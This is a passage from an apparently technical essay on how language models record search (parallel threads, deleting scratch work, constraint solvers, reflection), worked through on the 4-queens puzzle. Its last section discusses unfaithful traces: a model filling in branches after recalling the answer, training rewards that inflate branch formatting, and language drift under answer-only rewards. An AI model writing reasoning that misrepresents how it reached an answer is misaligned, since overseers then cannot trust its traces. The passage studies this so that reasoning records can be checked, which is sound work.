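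The labels are easy to get wrong. The "subtasks" in the paper's own Game of 24 example include trying 6 as a multiplier and trying a division. By the paper's definition these are trials, because the division leads to the answer and the model could have skipped the multiplier attempt.

Estimates of how much models search also disagree. On two sets of problems, Zhang and colleagues classify 68.5% and 73.8% of DeepSeek-R1's parallelizable steps as trials. *Multiverse* reports that competing paths make up only about a fifth of the model's parallelizable branches. The two studies used different problems and counted different units.

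Another variant lets threads exchange messages before they finish. In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) used it for 3-SAT, with a parent stopping its other children as soon as one found a solution. At every problem size they tested, this was faster than waiting for all the children. In 4-queens, the thread for Q1=2 needs no further guesses, so it might finish while the thread for Q1=1 has refuted only Q2=3. The record would then show that 2, 4, 1, 3 is a solution, but not whether Q1=1 has one too. A reader needs to know that the parent stopped the Q1=1 thread, because an unfinished branch can look like a failed one.

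Liu and colleagues also trained a model to solve Sudoku with one thread per cell. Each thread sends its digit to the cells in the same row, column and box. The model solved 72% of 25×25 grids, while GPT-5 Pro without tools solved 4 of 20. These puzzles never require a guess, so they test parallel propagation but not backtracking.

### Scratch work that disappears

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that deletes finished branches from the model's context. The model writes an opening marker, its working, a separator, the result and a closing marker. As soon as the closing marker appears, a program deletes the working and all the markers, leaving only the result.

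In 4-queens, the model would open a piece of work for Q1=1 and another inside it for Q2=3. It would write that column 3 has no free row, then close the inner piece with the result "Q2=3 fails". The program would then delete the remark about column 3. After Q2=4 fails in the same way, the model would close the outer piece with "Q1=1 fails", and the program would delete both inner results. When the model moves on to Q1=2, only "Q1=1 fails" would remain from the three nodes.

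The savings are large on problems that need a lot of search. The table compares small transformers with and without deletion. QBF is a harder variant of SAT in which the formula must hold for every value of some variables. Einstein's puzzle is a logic puzzle about five houses and their owners.

| Problem | Longest text without deletion (tokens) | Longest text with deletion (tokens) | Accuracy without and with deletion |
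|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 | 50% and 100% |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 | 73% and 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle | 151,192 | 3,335 | 25% and 97% |

All these models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, which put the version without deletion at a severe disadvantage. Deletion reduces the number of tokens the model has to keep, but not the number it writes. The paper proves that a suitable transformer can carry out any computation that takes T steps and S memory cells by writing a number of tokens proportional to T, while keeping its context within a length proportional to S. For a depth-first search, S can be roughly the depth of the tree even when T is exponential in that depth.

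A developer can save the deleted text for readers. The opening and closing markers then work like the U's and D's of a walk through the tree, so readers can recover the shape of the search without interpreting the text. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines the same deletion rule with an external memory, and readers of such a system's trace would also need a record of that memory.

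After the working is deleted, it can affect later tokens only through the result, which is also a guarantee that an ordinary trace doesn't give. The system recomputes its stored calculations for the result, so they can't carry over information from the deleted text. Separate threads offer a similar guarantee, since a child thread can't use what its sibling wrote. These formats can rule out some influences on the answer, but they can't show that the remaining text influenced it.

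### Handing the search to a solver

The model can also leave the search to a constraint solver. The model writes down the variables, domains and constraints, and the solver returns a solution and, on request, a log that a separate program can check. For 4-queens, the log could list every event or only the failed combinations of guesses.

The weak point is then the translation. If the model omits the diagonal rule, the solver may correctly solve the wrong puzzle, returning 1, 2, 3, 4 with a faithful log of its search. The log also can't show why the model described the puzzle as it did.

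The surrounding software determines whether the log reaches anyone. *SPL* (2026), a language for combining model calls with exact computation, lets solver steps run in parallel branches. Each branch works on its own copy of the data and returns a named result when it finishes, so the result would have to include the log.

### One trace that learns from its failures

Separate branches help only if they don't need each other's results. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a task in which a model sees a shuffled list of the links in a graph and must decide which of two target nodes is connected to a starting node. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they prove that one trace of polynomial length can solve this task, while a majority vote over polynomially many independent traces of constant length does barely better than guessing.

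A simpler model of the task shows why. Suppose the graph is two separate paths, each with L links, and the start and the targets are at their ends. If each step reveals the neighbours of one node, L − 1 steps are enough to follow the path from the start. With at most (L − 2)/2 steps, the explored parts of the graph can't show which target is connected to the start, so the chance of a correct answer is exactly one half. Voting doesn't help, because no attempt gives any information about which target is correct.

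Mirtaheri and colleagues' "bridge" graphs add wrong turns. A walker who picks randomly among unvisited neighbours follows the shortest route through d sections with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)). For five sections, this is 1 in 768, so an even chance of at least one success takes about 530 independent attempts. A small transformer trained on the shortest routes never produced a valid route on these graphs when it wrote its most likely answer, whereas one trained on depth-first searches, including their dead ends, always did. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that writing out the search helps in deep trees. Mirtaheri and colleagues stress that the result is specific to their task, and that adding parallel attempts can become the better use of computation once each trace is long enough.

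A long trace also lets a model use its failures. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, ask when this is better than starting afresh each time. In their model, each failed attempt leads to a reflection that marks one step as wrong. If n(h, a) is the number of times the model has marked step a after the partial solution h, the step's score becomes

score(a) = original score(a) − η · n(h, a),

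where η is a positive constant. Each mark therefore multiplies the step's relative probability by e^(−η).

The number of attempts needed depends on which step the reflection marks. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two equally likely options each, and only one sequence is correct. Independent attempts succeed about once in a million. If every reflection finds the first wrong step and the model never repeats it, the model can fail at most 20 times, because only 20 wrong options branch off the correct path. Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of attempts remains polynomial even if reflections are only sometimes right about the first error. But if reflections catch errors only in the second half, the chance of a correct first step does not improve in the first 1,023 attempts.

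In 4-queens, rejecting the last queen's placement on a board rules out one of the 256 assignments, while rejecting Q1=1 rules out 64. The theory also assumes that a model never resumes from partial solutions it has rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models do resume from them, and that this accounts for many of their failures. A program that stores the search tree can prevent it.

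The update rule uses only the marked steps and their counts, so a model doesn't need to keep the text that led to each rejection. This helps explain why PENCIL can delete so much text and still solve the problem. But a reader needs that evidence to check a rejection.

### A minimal branch record

A written search can give readers what they need without recording every solver event. It needs a name for each guess, the alternatives left open, the evidence for each rejection, and the point to which the search returns. Here is the 4-queens run in this form:

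- A: guess Q1=1 from the start. Open: Q1=2, Q1=3, Q1=4.
- B: guess Q2=3 under A. Open: Q2=4.
- Reject B: Q1=1 and Q2=3 attack all of column 3. Return to A.
- C: guess Q2=4 under A. Open: none.
- Reject C: it forces Q3=2, which leaves column 4 no free row. Return to A.
- Reject A: B and C failed. Return to the start.
- D: guess Q1=2 from the start. Open: Q1=3, Q1=4.
- Solution under D: it forces Q2=4, Q3=1 and Q4=3.

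This takes 80 words, counting an expression such as "Q1=1" as one. A looser version might read:

"Let me try Q1=1. Then Q2=3 leaves nothing for column 3, so that fails. Wait, what about Q2=4? Then Q3 would have to be 2, but that blocks column 4. So let me try Q1=2. Then Q2=4, Q3=1 and Q4=3, and that works."

That is 43 words, so the record is nearly twice as long. The record helps most when the model makes a mistake. If the model skipped Q2=4, the prose would still read smoothly, but the record would show that A was rejected while Q2=4 was still open. A simple program could detect this mistake, as well as a return to a guess that doesn't exist.

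The record keeps GenTra4CP's labelled choice points and returns but drops most of the propagation, which a reader who knows the rules can recompute. For other kinds of search, the record needs one more verdict, "set aside", for branches that a program stopped or dropped because of a low score. These branches need no evidence, but they can't count towards a proof that no solution exists.

The record still grows with the tree, at about 16 words per node. For larger searches, a model could write out the tree only to a certain depth and attach a checkable proof for everything below that.

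### What a format cannot secure

Even if the record is perfect, the model may have remembered the solution and filled in the branches to fit it. Using separate threads doesn't rule this out, since a thread that receives the puzzle can still solve it internally and write the branches afterwards.

Training can even reward a model for using the branching format. When the final answer is correct, Parason's reinforcement learning adds a bonus based on the share of tokens in trial branches. With the largest bonus, the proportion of responses with parallel branches rose from 69.3% to 98.8%. Average accuracy rose by about two points, so the branches may well have helped. But when training rewards trial branches directly, their presence is poor evidence that the model was undecided.

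More often, training rewards only the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show why this leaves the text unprotected. For a question x, a trace z and an answer y, the probability of the answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all possible traces z.

The reward depends only on this sum, so a model can change how it writes its traces without losing reward as long as the sum stays the same. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on such a reward doesn't limit how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on example texts does.

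They also trained three small models on school maths problems, either by reinforcement learning on answers or by imitation of written solutions. To measure readability, they cut each trace off at successive tenths and had three other models guess its final answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were less readable than those from imitation, even at similar accuracy. They were also harder for models from other runs of the same training to follow than the imitation traces were, which suggests that the models developed different habits in each run.

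Qwen's traces showed almost no difference in readability. The model could already solve many of the problems before training, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, which is also when a record of its search would be most useful. Their evidence comes from three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems. The test also penalizes a trace in which the answer appears late, even if every sentence is clear.

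Their stronger claim, that limiting drift necessarily limits reward, has less bearing on readability than it seems to, because they measure drift as distance from what people would write, including the answers people would give. A model that wrote a clear and correct solution to a problem most people get wrong would therefore count as having drifted.

Training on answers alone doesn't encourage accuracy equally across the entries in a branch record. If the model uses its list of open alternatives to choose the next guess, a wrong entry can keep it from finding the solution, so training puts some pressure on the list to stay usable, though not necessarily in words that a person would understand. That pressure may not extend to the evidence for a rejection. Once the model has written "Reject B", it can continue without the reason, and a false reason attached to a correct rejection may not affect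 its answer.
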